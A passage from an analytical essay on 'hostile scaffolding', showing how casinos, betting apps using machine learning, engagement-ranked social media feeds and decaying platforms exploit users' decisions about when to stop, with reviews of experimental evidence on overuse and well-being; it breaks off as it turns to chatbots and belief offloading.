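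Schüll described a further step to Selinger in 2015, when companies were seeking patents for machines that would reward players from within the game. Casinos can't legally change a game's odds during a session, so the designers proposed fixing the odds at the lowest legal payout and putting an extra percentage of the stakes into a "bonus pot". If the legal minimum is 85% and the machine sets aside another 3%, a player who stakes $600 an hour adds $18 an hour to the pot. When the software detects that the player is close to leaving, it pays out some of that money. The payout looks like luck to the player, but it comes from their own stakes. Schüll considered it disingenuous to call the pot marketing rather than part of the game, because players couldn't tell the difference.

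Outsiders can't easily tell how well such offers work. Spurrett calls the industry's methods highly effective and points out that machines now dominate casino floors and revenues. But machines also need fewer staff than card tables, so casinos would have a reason to install more of them even if the offers kept no one playing. A casino could measure the effect by withholding offers from some players at random, though it would have little reason to publish the result.

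Timms and Spurrett regard player tracking as deep hostile scaffolding, because the casino processes a great deal of data to estimate players' feelings and influence them. Timms's dissertation compares it to a smartwatch that measures its wearer's stress and suggests breathing exercises. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a smartwatch does something its wearer wants, whereas gamblers don't ask the casino to work out when they should stop. They rely on the machine to produce a certain feeling, and on their discouragement after losing as a cue to leave. Tracking lets the casino remove that discouragement at the right moment, while the odds stay as bad as before. Much of the processing takes place outside the player's head, but it is the casino's own rather than something the player has handed over, and what reaches the player may be a fairly shallow cue.

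Player tracking helps to answer an objection from Sterelny, who doubted that hostile scaffolding would be common. He accepted that a swindler might alter Otto's notebook, but argued in 2010 that people would seldom profit from corrupting resources that many others share. In his example, someone who wrote a misleading phrasebook couldn't know who would use it, when, or with what result. Timms and Spurrett reply that this limits hostile scaffolding without ruling it out. A casino knows who is playing because the player has inserted a card. It can choose when to make an offer and estimate how much money the offer will bring in.

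### Removing occasions to stop

Offers are aimed at players who are close to leaving. Casinos can also make it less likely that players think about leaving at all.

Older machines took cash or tokens, so players had to pause when they ran out. Spurrett points out that people could use this to control their gambling by bringing only as much money as they were willing to lose. Someone who took $100 into a casino and left their bank card at home could lose no more than $100, however they felt later in the evening. Limited cash was benign scaffolding that players set up for themselves. They could see how much they had lost from how much was left, and running out reminded them of their earlier decision and prompted them to consider stopping.

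Since the late 1990s, where the law allows it, casinos have installed kiosks that dispense cash and let players get around daily withdrawal limits, draw on several accounts and increase their credit limits. Some jurisdictions also allow bank card terminals on the slot machines themselves. A player can still decide to lose no more than $100, but now has to remember the decision and keep to it, because running out of cash no longer forces them to stop. Spurrett adds that playing with credits weakens the connection between gambling and the other things a person needs money for.

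Casinos have removed other interruptions too. Players can order food and drink from some machines, and extra screens show live sport, so players can watch a match while they gamble. Some players would miss these conveniences. Ordering a meal at the machine is benign for getting something to eat, but it also removes a break in which the player might have decided to go home. It is hostile for the decision about whether to stop if the casino offers it partly because players then gamble more.

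A casino's layout can also steer people. Bill Friedman, who wrote a leading handbook of casino design, recommended maze-like floors with short, narrow aisles that end at slot machines, so that visitors see little except the machines just ahead. Gently curving passages bring people into gambling areas without a sharp turn that might make them notice where they are going. Timms's dissertation classes these features as shallow hostile scaffolding when they draw in people who came for some other reason. It retells Schüll's account of Todd, a man at a Gamblers Anonymous meeting who had once crossed a casino to meet friends at a restaurant. He did not gamble, but he felt lost and struggled to look away from the machines. Paramedics who had to reach heart attack victims in casinos also told Schüll how confusing the buildings were.

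The evidence that layout and atmosphere prolong play is uneven. Friedman was promoting his own method, and other designers prefer open, relaxing surroundings. Timms leaves out the often-mentioned lack of clocks and natural light because Griffiths (2009) found little research on how it affects players. A 1995 study by Hirsch reported that slot machines brought in 45% more when the area around them was pleasantly scented, but that is a surprisingly large effect to rest on a single study.

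Casinos can watch what happens on their own floors, so they do not have to rely on general theories of design. At a trade show in 2007, Schüll saw a demonstration of software that turned tracking data into coloured maps of where people were playing. One map showed women under thirty leaving a popular group of machines at the same time every evening, while men over fifty took their seats. The men had just come out of a nearby show and were pestering the women. The casino set up a protected area with the women's favourite machines and wrote to tell them about it, and its profits soon exceeded their earlier level. The change presumably served the women's interest in playing undisturbed, but it also removed something that had been getting them to leave.

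### The zone

Many regular players don't want interruptions. In more than fifteen years of research in Las Vegas, featured on the podcast 99% Invisible, Schüll found that many slot machine players gamble less to win than to keep playing. They want to stay in what they call "the zone", a trance-like state in which they lose track of time and their surroundings. A gambler named Mollie told Schüll that the zone was "like being in the eye of a storm", with the machine clear in front of her and the rest of the world spinning around her. Some players invent signals to tell waitresses to leave them alone. Schüll also watched footage of gamblers who kept playing with an unconscious man lying at their feet.

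Psychologists use the word "flow" for complete absorption in an activity, such as climbing or playing music, and usually consider it good. Some gambling researchers call the similar state at slot machines "dark flow" because it can come with harm. For players who want this state, the machine is dependable affective scaffolding. As Spurrett observes, they may trust it to get them into the zone but not to make them money. Winning is useful to these players mainly because it pays for more play.

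Fast play seems to be part of the attraction. Spurrett reports that addicted gamblers often prefer high speeds and mention them when they describe the zone. Some machines switch off animations for people who play quickly. This suits players who want to be absorbed, and it increases the plays per hour in the revenue formula. Preferring the faster machine doesn't mean it is good for them, since absorption makes it harder to notice how much time and money they have spent.

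Schüll's interviews are good evidence that the zone exists and that some people seek it out. They can't show how common it is among ordinary visitors, and they don't separate the effect of the machines from the effect of problems players already had. Timms's dissertation describes some players using the machines to manage their feelings. People who are already distressed may be more likely to want a state where everything else disappears.

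Timms and Spurrett, relying on Schüll's 2012 book, report that machines have come to account for most cases of gambling addiction, and that people become addicted to them dramatically faster than to other forms of gambling. The number of machines could partly explain the first finding, since a common product will produce more addicts than an equally addictive rare one. It is harder to explain the speed of addiction that way. The speed fits the idea that rapid, uninterrupted play is especially risky, although people whose gambling is already getting worse may also choose machines because they are fast. Spurrett notes that online gambling now rivals machines as a source of addiction.

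### Online gambling and AI

Online operators don't need to install cash machines or bring food to the customer's seat, because people can gamble at home on phones that are already connected to their banks. Gamblers told researchers working for the charity GambleAware that betting sites encouraged them to become engrossed and that money spent online didn't "feel real". Tracking is also easier online, because customers have to log in and every tap leaves a record.

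*AI and interactive gambling* (2026), a report by the Australian communications regulator ACMA, describes how betting companies use these records. Operators have long used machine learning to show different things to different customers, but newer tools do it faster and on a larger scale. Sportsbet, which has close to half of Australia's online betting market, processes live data to decide which bets and other content each customer sees. ACMA concludes that such tools can influence whether people bet, how they bet and how long they stay. It also warns that some claims about AI in gambling are speculative and that companies are reluctant to disclose what they do.

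Marketing aimed at the operators is more direct. Scaleo, which sells software to online casinos, advises them to look for early signs that a customer will leave, including changes in how fast they lose money and shorter, more broken sessions. It also recommends predicting the smallest incentive that will bring a customer back. This is the same calculation as the $5 voucher, but software works out the amount for each person. IAGR, an international association of gambling regulators, warns that AI could respond to a losing streak with a promotion that expires unless the customer soon places another bet. The deadline would leave the customer less time to think when stopping might be wisest.

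In September 2026 the New York Times published an investigation of DraftKings, an American company that offers sports betting and online casino games. One of its main findings, summarised in Tupikova's *NYT* (2026), was that in 2023 a DraftKings model ranked online casino players by how much they would lose per promotion, and the company steered bonuses towards those at the top. The company also shelved a model that dealt with harm to customers. Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) notes that former employees spoke to the newspaper on the record. *DraftKings Is Using AI to Supercharge the Harms of Online Behavioral Advertising* (Nishar, 2026) describes the company as using AI to find customers who are likely both to lose and to respond to promotions.

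In November, DraftKings told three Democratic lawmakers that it does not target likely losers, but it withheld figures on losses and revenue (Tupikova, 2026, *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*). The Massachusetts Gaming Commission has told its staff to question DraftKings and to survey how every licensed operator uses AI (Tupikova, 2026, *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*). Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges* describes a proposed class action over the same practices, whose claims have not been proven.

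The Harrah's system predicted when a player would leave, whereas the DraftKings model reportedly predicted how much money a bonus would bring in, which is closer to what a casino ultimately wants to know. Suppose a $5 bonus leads one customer to lose another $24 and a second to lose another $6. The company gains $19 from the first and $1 from the second, so it earns more by sending bonuses to people like the first. Because a gambling company's revenue from a customer is the money that customer loses, software that targets the most profitable responses to a bonus will tend to favour heavy losers, even if nobody at the company set out to find people with a gambling problem. Under the criteria for hostile scaffolding, that lack of intent would not excuse the system.

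Operators can also use the same kinds of data to identify customers who are in trouble. ACMA reports that Sweden, Denmark and the UK require operators to detect signs of harmful gambling and intervene, and that several companies use AI to do so. An operator that sees longer sessions and rising bets could suggest a break or send a bonus. Because the prediction may be the same, the operator's response is better evidence than the prediction of whose interests the system serves.

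### Do customers get what they pay for?

The industry's main defence is that gambling is entertainment, and that most customers pay a price they accept. Theatres also charge for a night out and hope the audience will stay for a drink, and nobody calls them hostile. When some customers become addicted, the industry tends to say the cause lies in them. Carrigan, in *the politics of denying causal power to objects*, quotes Schüll's book on a 2010 American Gaming Association paper, which argued that the problem lies within individuals and not in the products they abuse. DraftKings has taken a more moderate position. Its chief executive, Jason Robins, told Fortune (2024) that individuals bear some responsibility but that the company also has a part to play. He pointed to tools that let customers limit their spending and time, and to a team that contacts customers who seem at risk.

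For casual players, much of this defence is right. Someone who sets aside $100 for an evening, enjoys it and goes home when the money runs out has got what they wanted. The comparison with the theatre is weaker for a player who hasn't decided when to stop. Unlike the price of a theatre ticket, the cost of an evening's gambling depends on how fast and how long the customer plays, and the casino works to increase both. Spurrett points out that almost every player has some limit of time or money, or will eventually reach a point where more gambling interferes with work or relationships. A casual player who accepts a $5 voucher and happily plays for another half hour may have no complaint. But if the voucher leads them to play past a limit they meant to keep, their willingness to pay for the original evening doesn't show that they accepted the extra cost.

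Addicted players also choose each bet, and the bet may even give them the absorption they want. But they may lose money they need for other things and wish they gambled less, so their choices are much weaker evidence that gambling serves their overall interests. A system that detects when such a player is about to stop and gives them a reason to continue interferes at one of the few times when they might act on their wish to gamble less.

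A few heavy gamblers can provide most of a casino's revenue. If 95 of a casino's 100 customers each lose $100 a year and the other five each lose $3,000, those five provide $15,000 of the casino's $24,500 in revenue, or 61%. The industry's claim that most of its customers gamble moderately would then be true, and so would its critics' claim that most of its money comes from people who don't.

The real proportion varies from place to place and is hard to establish. Harrigan and Dixon cite an estimate that about 60% of Ontario's slot machine revenue comes from problem gamblers, which is close to the invented figure. Spurrett, following Schüll, says that regular gamblers provide most machine revenue, but this group includes people who gamble often without a problem. Neither figure is recent or covers today's betting apps. Operators could work out much of the answer from their own accounts, so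 the figures that DraftKings withheld from Congress would be among the most helpful.

A lawsuit filed in 2026 gives some idea of how much people can lose on betting apps. Bloomberg Government's *NFL, DraftKings, FanDuel Sued Over Addictive Product Designs* reports that one plaintiff, named Sage, staked more than $1.6 million on FanDuel and lost $133,000, or about 8% of his stakes. He lost another $42,000 on DraftKings. An edge of this size becomes ruinous when someone bets the same money over and over. Front Office Sports (2026) reports that a Pennsylvania suit also accuses the National Football League of profiting from "microbetting", or betting on small events during a game, such as the next play. A microbet can settle in moments, rather than the hours it takes to settle a bet on the final score, so the customer can quickly place another.

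Sage and a second plaintiff, Thompson, say they had bet in shops and through bookmakers without trouble but were quickly hooked once they began using the apps. If this is true, it counts against the idea that the problem lies only within individuals, because the same people had trouble only with the apps. But both men are suing the companies, and other things in their lives may have changed.

The philosopher and economist Don Ross (2020) offers a broader reply to the claim that addiction is a defect in the addict. Elephants and baboons sometimes get drunk on weakly alcoholic food that they find, but they don't become addicted, because they can't control when they will find more. Humans can control their access, because they have learned to refine and store alcohol and nicotine, and to build places such as casinos where they can gamble whenever they like. Ross calls these engineered addictive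 environments.

Gambling machines exploit an ordinary way of learning. People and other mammals learn by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting their expectations. Ross argues that the quick cycle of bet and result is highly rewarding to the brain's learning system, but that this system can't settle on a model of random results, so it keeps searching for a pattern that isn't there. Slot machines didn't exist when the system evolved, so Ross thinks a person whose learning system works normally can still become addicted. Timms and Spurrett agree, and add that casinos strengthen the effect with player tracking and misleading displays.

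Ross's account explains why a healthy person can become addicted, but most people who try a slot machine don't become addicted, so differences between people must also matter. Spurrett cites work by the philosopher Lavallee on why people who are poor, under stress or living with past trauma may find drugs especially valuable for managing their feelings, and extends the point to gambling. Casinos did not cause all of these troubles. Some of the people they exploit would still look for relief even if every machine stopped making offers, although they might find it easier to leave.

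## Feeds and apps optimised for engagement

A casino owns the building, the machines and the records of everyone who plays with a card. Most of the tools people think with have no owner with that much control, which is one reason Sterelny expected hostile scaffolding to be rare. In 2010 he considered how someone might misuse the maps of an underground railway. Passengers find copies in stations, in carriages and in print, so a swindler who wanted to send one of them to the wrong station would have to alter a great many maps, and couldn't know when the victim would look at one.

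Whoever wrote the misleading phrasebook has the same problem, and gains nothing from the readers' confusion. Timms and Spurrett explain that Sterelny also thought that sharing a tool makes it more reliable, and that manipulation is mostly a danger in high-stakes dealings between two people.

### When manipulation pays

According to Timms and Spurrett, hostile scaffolding will pay when someone can place it around the people it exploits and the returns more than cover the costs. Put simply, the condition is

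n × g > C

where n is the number of people who use the structure, g is the average gain from each of them, and C is the total cost of making it, keeping it in place and dealing with the consequences if people find out. The false railway map fails because the swindler has to pay for hundreds of copies to exploit one passenger. The phrasebook might reach thousands of people, but g is zero.

A social media company gains from anyone who stays on its app, so it doesn't have to pick a victim. Suppose, using invented figures, that it earns 20 cents from advertisers for each hour someone spends on the app, and a change to the app keeps 100 million people there for one more minute a day. Each person brings in an extra third of a cent a day, or about $333,000 in total. If the change cost $5 million to develop and test, the company recovers its money in 15 days. Over a year, the change brings in about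 $122 million, which is only $1.22 from each user, who spends about six more hours on the app.

Connected devices affect every term in the condition. The number of users can be huge. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that over 5 billion people use social media, for more than two hours a day on average. The gain per user can rise because the company can adjust the product to what each person has done before, then see whether the adjustment worked. By contrast, Timms and Spurrett call the phrasebook prank "ballistic" because its author has no contact with the victims once the book is out. Costs fall because a company can control what people see through an app they carry with them and no longer needs a large building.

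Personalised feeds also remove much of the protection that Sterelny saw in shared tools. Each user's feed is different, so someone who doubts theirs has nothing to compare it with, whereas a passenger who doubts a railway map can check it against another.

The condition predicts which changes will be profitable, but those changes need not be hostile. For example, people might spend another minute a day on an app because it has become more useful.

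### As bad as it can be?

In *The Extended Cuckoo*, Spurrett argues that hostile scaffolding will tend to be as bad as it can be. He points out that companies can search for profitable manipulation in ways that natural selection can't. Each stage in the evolution of a cuckoo's trick has to give the bird a net benefit, whereas a company can fund prototypes that don't work yet. It can test new versions on some of its users, funding the trials with income from the existing product, and it can use software that learns by trial and error as people interact with it. Schools and governments often take longer to respond than companies take to make the next change.

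Spurrett qualifies his own argument by noting that exploiters gain nothing extra from making a harm worse, unless they are malicious. We should therefore expect companies to do whatever earns the most, which may be much less harmful than the worst they could do. An app that made people miserable enough to delete it would lose all the time they might have spent on it later.

He names education and regulation as the main protections. Education can make people harder to manipulate, which reduces the gain from trying, and regulation can increase the penalty for getting caught. Competition might also help if people could leave for a less absorbing app. But people want to be where their friends are, and Allcott and colleagues suggest that when there are only a few large networks, they may have less incentive to compete on things that benefit users. Rivals may also compete to hold the same people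 for longer. A company's reputation is probably a weak check, because someone who has lost an evening to an app can seldom tell which feature was responsible.

### From the casino floor to the feed

Voinea, Marin and Vică (2024) compare social media with slot machines in detail. They introduce the attentional scaffold, a designed structure that systematically influences what people attend to and so helps or harms their ability to achieve their goals. An alarm that reminds someone of a colleague's birthday is a benign example. A supermarket layout is hostile if it draws shoppers away from their lists and towards things they later regret buying. Voinea and colleagues think social media platforms are hostile for many of their users, because the platforms make money by holding people's attention for longer than those people want.

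Voinea and colleagues mainly compare feeds to slot machines, because both give unpredictable rewards. A slot machine pays out at irregular intervals, and someone who refreshes a feed may find something wonderful or nothing of interest. The reward can be a surprising or moving post, or a sign of approval such as a like or a comment. They cite an analysis of over a million posts by more than 4,000 people, which found that posting followed the same reward-seeking principles that psychologists have studied in laboratory animals.

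Feeds are less like slot machines than they first appear, because a casino chooses how often its machines pay, while much of a feed's unpredictability comes from the people who post on it. Letters also used to arrive at irregular intervals, and people were eager to check for them. The comparison would be much closer if a company withheld some like notifications until a user seemed about to leave.

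Endless scrolling keeps loading new posts, which removes a prompt to think about whether to continue. A newspaper reader gets that prompt at the last page, and a casino gambler who brings only $100 in cash gets it when the money runs out. Autoplay starts the next video automatically, so viewers have to decide to stop rather than decide to watch another.

Notifications affect when users return to an app. Timms and Spurrett point out that social media users have to work out when to come back as well as when to stop, and that their interests can differ from the provider's on both. A casino can write to absent customers, but a phone can interrupt its owner at work or in bed. A notification that a friend has replied is benign scaffolding for keeping up a conversation, but one that recommends a stranger's post because the user hasn't opened the app for two days is harder to defend.

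User accounts work like the casino's player card, letting a company connect everything a person does on its app. Feeds have no exact counterpart to virtual reels, because they have no odds to misrepresent, but people do draw conclusions from them about what others think. Ardoline and Lenzo (2025) give the example of someone who trusts their Twitter feed to reflect common opinion. If the feed favours angry posts, this person will overestimate how angry people are, much as a gambler who sees too many jackpot symbols overestimates the chance of a jackpot.

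Unlike Timms and Spurrett, Voinea and colleagues distinguish hostile scaffolds from accidentally harmful ones by the intention behind their design. Yet they also say that companies build ranking algorithms to find patterns that maximise engagement, not specifically to get people hooked. This makes it unclear whether the algorithms are hostile by their own standard. Timms and Spurrett's criteria avoid this problem because they leave out intention.

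### How ranking can prolong use without anyone intending it

Voinea and colleagues, following Arvind Narayanan, define engagement as any score based only on a user's moment-to-moment actions, such as clicking, replying or watching. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it. TikTok reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like or comment on it.

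A simplified version of such a system works as follows:

1. The software gathers posts that a user might see.
2. For each post, a statistical model estimates how likely the user is to take each action, based on what this user and similar users did before.
3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
4. It shows the posts with the highest scores first.
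5. It records what the user does, and these records improve the next round of predictions.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photos have a 30% chance of getting a like from the user and a 2% chance of getting a reply, so they score 0.30 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.50. An insulting post about the user's favourite politician has a 5% chance of a like but a 10% chance of an angry reply, so it scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 10 = 1.05 and appears first. The company may have given replies a high weight to encourage conversation, and nobody there needs to have thought about insults. But the score doesn't measure whether the user was glad to see the post.

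Companies also compare whole versions of a product by randomly assigning users to them. Milli and colleagues report that in Twitter's own tests, people spent more time on the platform when tweets were ranked for engagement than when they appeared in date order. A company that keeps whichever version people use most will tend to collect features that make it hard to stop, even if its staff don't know why those features work. Like the hot-air curing of tobacco, these features can be hostile without anyone intending harm.

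The same process also selects features that people really like. Allcott and colleagues (2026) distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. People use an addictive feature in the moment but would choose to do without it if they decided in advance. An engaging feature is entertaining enough that they would want to set aside more time for it. Both increase the time people spend, so neither a company nor an outside critic can tell them apart from time figures alone.

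It is also easy to blame ranking for choices people make themselves. Spurrett cites a 2021 study which found that YouTube's algorithm seems to amplify extremist content and conspiracy theories. But according to Milli and colleagues, other studies have found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. To show that ranking is responsible, researchers have to compare what it shows people with what they asked for.

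### What people say they want to see

Milli and colleagues made this comparison in February 2023 with 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

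The tweets that the engagement ranking chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranking also favoured tweets hostile to the other political side, and the tweets it chose left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

Even so, people liked the tweets chosen by engagement ranking slightly more overall than those they would have seen in date order, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked its choice of political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political result supports the charge of hostility for that kind of content, but the overall result counts against the broader claim that ranked feeds consist mainly of things people don't want.

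The researchers then rearranged each person's twenty or so tweets according to what that person said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. People's stated wishes are therefore an imperfect guide to what is good for them, especially if they benefit from hearing from people who disagree with them.

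The study looked at a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. It may also understate the influence of ranking, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them. But the effects on readers may not last. Experiments that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds found no significant effect on how they felt about their political opponents when researchers asked them between two weeks and three months later.

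### Scores and streaks

Feeds can influence what people want as well as how long they stay. Nguyen argues that Twitter turns conversation into a game by scoring it. People talk for many reasons, such as to understand something, comfort a friend or change someone's mind, but Twitter counts only likes, retweets and followers. In a real game, players can enjoy chasing a simple goal for an hour and then forget about it, but someone who adopts Twitter's score as their goal in conversation changes their reason for talking.

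There is some evidence that scores affect behaviour. Voinea and colleagues cite studies in which people spent more time on a platform after posting, apparently to watch for reactions, and those who received more likes used the platform more. Those who received more likes also reported feeling happier, so the scores may be giving them something they value.

A count of likes is accurate and saves people the work of finding out how a post was received, so it is benign scaffolding for that task. It becomes harmful when users judge a post by the count instead of asking a harder question, such as whether the post was true or kind. They are succeeding by the new standard, so we can identify the loss only by comparing that standard with what they cared about before. If the platform keeps the count on display because people return to check it, the platform gains from this substitution and the scaffolding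 is hostile.

Many apps also count how many days in a row someone has used them. Suppose a woman learning Italian with an app has a 200-day streak. The streak helps her if it gets her to practise on evenings when she would otherwise forget. But if she opens the app at five to midnight and repeats an easy exercise, she keeps the streak without learning much. A company that cared mainly about her Italian could let her pause the streak during a holiday, or award it for progress instead of attendance. If the company dropped these changes because they reduced daily use, despite finding that they improved learning, it would be using the streak to benefit itself to her detriment.

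### Platforms that get worse once people depend on them

Ardoline and Lenzo examine platform decay, their term for the decline of large internet services. The writer Cory Doctorow named the same process "enshittification". A company begins by offering something useful, usually for free, and attracts many users. It then sells access to those users to businesses, mostly advertisers. Once its serious competitors have gone, it charges the businesses more, cuts costs and redesigns the service in ways that make money but leave it less useful. Users stay because there is no comparable service to switch to.

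Ardoline and Lenzo's main example is Google search. They argue that people come to rely on it as a kind of memory, remembering how to find a fact instead of the fact itself. When Google puts advertisements where the most relevant results used to be, it directs people away from what they were looking for and towards whoever has paid. Ardoline and Lenzo call this hostile scaffolding. They similarly criticise Amazon's search for placing sponsored products above more relevant ones.

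Search is in some ways a clearer case than a social media feed. Someone who searches for a train timetable wants to find it, and we can tell that an advertisement in its place doesn't help them without deciding what makes a good life. The company also influences the layout and earns money from the advertisement. Some advertisements are what the person wanted, though, so each placement has to be judged by whether it displaced something better. Results can also get worse because websites find ways to fool the ranking. The scaffolding may still be hostile in that case, but it is the website that benefits.

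Platform decay is more like the tampering with Otto's notebook than the timber merchant's slide rule, because the tool worked properly while its user was learning to trust it. Ardoline and Lenzo say that deliberately making such a platform worse is ethically equivalent to tearing pages out of the notebook, or even to damaging the user's brain. Their argument relies on the claim that some platforms are part of their users' thinking, but they think the decline would also be a harm if users depended on the platforms in a weaker way.

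The comparison with Otto's notebook seems too strong. The notebook holds information he can't replace, whereas someone who gets a poor search result can often try another query. Google also doesn't owe its users the same service they had ten years ago. But people who have stopped learning other ways to find things lose an ability when the service gets worse. Ardoline and Lenzo point out that they lose something even if they notice the decline, because a person who has to check whether every result is an advertisement can no longer rely on the tool without thinking.

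### Do people use social media more than they want to?

Voinea and colleagues cite surveys in which 36% of American teenagers and 32% of adults thought they spent too much time on social media. These answers alone are weak evidence that people want to use it less, since people may say the same about television without really wanting to watch less.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested what people would do when they had a chance to cut down on social media. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Each participant installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers counted all six as social media use, although people also use browsers for many other things.

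Some participants, chosen at random, received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They reduced it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Allcott and colleagues interpret this as a sign of habit, since using the apps less for a while made people use them less later.

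The researchers separately let some participants set daily time limits for their apps. Once someone reached a limit, the phone blocked the app, and usually they couldn't override the block immediately. Participants weren't paid to set limits, but 78% of them set ones that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Their use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants valued three more weeks of access to the limits at $4.20. People who were already using their phones only as much as they wanted would have had little reason to pay for limits.

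Participants correctly predicted that the payments would still affect their app use after the payments ended. But they hardly cut down beforehand, even though they knew three weeks in advance that the payments were coming and cutting down early would have made the later reduction easier. They also repeatedly underestimated their future use, by about 6 minutes a day, even after the researchers had reminded them of their recent use. People can therefore know that an app is habit-forming and still take little account of this while using it.

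Using these results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that people would use the apps for 48 minutes a day less, or 31% less, if they had no problems with self-control. This is more than double the effect of the time limits because, in the model, extra use today builds a habit that leads to more use later. The effect also varies widely between people. In their 2026 report, they estimate that lack of self-control added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

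The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use during the first months of the pandemic, and the researchers helped them set limits that matched their own goals. An app that only offered limits in a menu would probably have had less effect. But when the researchers adjusted the results to reflect the American population, the estimated effect of self-control problems increased.

This experiment is some of the best evidence that social media can work against its users, because it compares their use with what they would have chosen for themselves. But everyone in it used the same apps with the same features, so it can't show how much of the extra use comes from endless scrolling, autoplay or ranking. People also consume more than they planned of products that don't adapt to them, such as chocolate. To establish hostility, researchers would need to vary a feature that the company controls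 and measure whether it makes people use the app for longer than they would have chosen.

### Does using less make people better off?

If the extra use does serious harm, people should benefit from cutting down. In the 2020 experiment, those who received payments scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a general measure of well-being. They found it easier to concentrate, but their happiness, satisfaction with life, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. Allcott and colleagues (2026) put the improvement in well-being at 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help therapy. They report a gain of the same size when people gave up Facebook for four weeks in an earlier experiment, and a gain of about 0.05 standard deviations when people gave up Facebook or Instagram for an additional five weeks in a later one.

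Newer studies disagree about mental health. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on four experiments with more than 870 young adults, in which telling people to use social media for no more than 30 or 60 minutes a day did not improve their mental health. But the vast majority of those asked to cut back went over their limit. The experiments therefore show that this kind of instruction doesn't help much, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen if people kept to it. Those who went over may have found the apps hard to put down, or may just not have cared about a limit somebody else had chosen.

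*Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* with a more positive result. The study suggests that young adults who use social media frequently and have symptoms of depression or anxiety may benefit from using it less. Both results could be right if cutting down helps a vulnerable minority and makes little difference to most people.

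The psychologist Christopher Ferguson doubts that social media does much harm. In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* (2026), he argues that time on social media predicts almost nothing about young people's mental health once researchers account for personality, family and school. He adds that there is no academic consensus that social media is harmful or addictive. The small and inconsistent effects in the experiments give his view some support, at least for the average user.

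Social media could be hostile even if Ferguson is right about mental health, because time is valuable in itself and a person can lose an hour a day to an app without becoming depressed. Critics who argue this, though, are accusing the companies of something much less serious than causing mental illness.

### Where the comparison with casinos breaks down

Social media users don't pay by the minute. Timms and Spurrett consider this irrelevant to hostility, because the companies' advertising revenue depends on time on device. That is enough to give them a motive. But a casino earns what a player loses, whereas a social media company earns as much from a minute someone enjoys as from one they regret. It could in principle do well from an app whose users were all happy with how long they spent on it.

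The criteria for hostile scaffolding require the gain to come from the harm, so only the unwanted time counts. As a rough guide, Allcott and colleagues estimate that 31% of use is more than people would choose. If every minute earns the same, nearly a third of the revenue from those users depends on their failure to stop. A company could survive without that money, but it would have a strong reason to keep it.

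Social media also helps people keep in touch with relatives, follow the news and find others who share an illness or a hobby. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, beyond anything they pay. These figures depend on many assumptions, but they suggest that an app can be hostile to users' decisions about when to stop and still leave most of them better off. Voinea and colleagues also accept that some people resist the temptations and use social media for their own purposes.

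Some people stay on social media mainly because others are on it, which has little to do with enjoyment or self-control. Allcott and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and others, which found that people seem to benefit from social media when the study measures what it is worth to them while everyone else is using it. Once the study also counted the harm to those who stay off, such as missing out on what their friends are doing, the overall effect was negative. Many people who joined because others had might prefer that nobody had joined.

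A teenager who deletes a social media app may no longer hear about parties, whereas a slot machine player can walk away without losing touch with anyone. A time limit wouldn't solve this problem, because the teenager isn't failing to stick to a plan. The pressure comes from friends, who don't profit from it and may feel trapped themselves. This makes social media more like high heels than cigarettes, because the harm depends on what everyone else is doing. But the company does profit, and it influences how strong the pressure is, for example by deciding whether people can see an invitation without an account.

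## Chatbots and AI companions

A social media feed chooses which posts people see but mostly leaves them to decide what the posts mean. A chatbot also supplies an interpretation when someone asks it, for example, whether a friend treated them badly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to produce plausible replies to what a user types. People can use them to look up facts or do sums, as they would use a notebook or a slide rule, but also to weigh a decision, judge a quarrel or form an opinion about a government policy.

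Most conversations with chatbots are fairly practical. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which the most common uses were practical guidance (28.8%), looking for information (24.4%) and writing (23.9%). Relationships and personal reflection came up in only 1.9% of messages. But practical guidance often includes a judgement. To recommend a pushchair, a chatbot has to decide whether weight matters more than price, a decision that a list of search results leaves to the parent.

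### When people offload a belief

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, use the term "belief offloading" for relying on something outside oneself to form, keep or revise a belief. They set three conditions:

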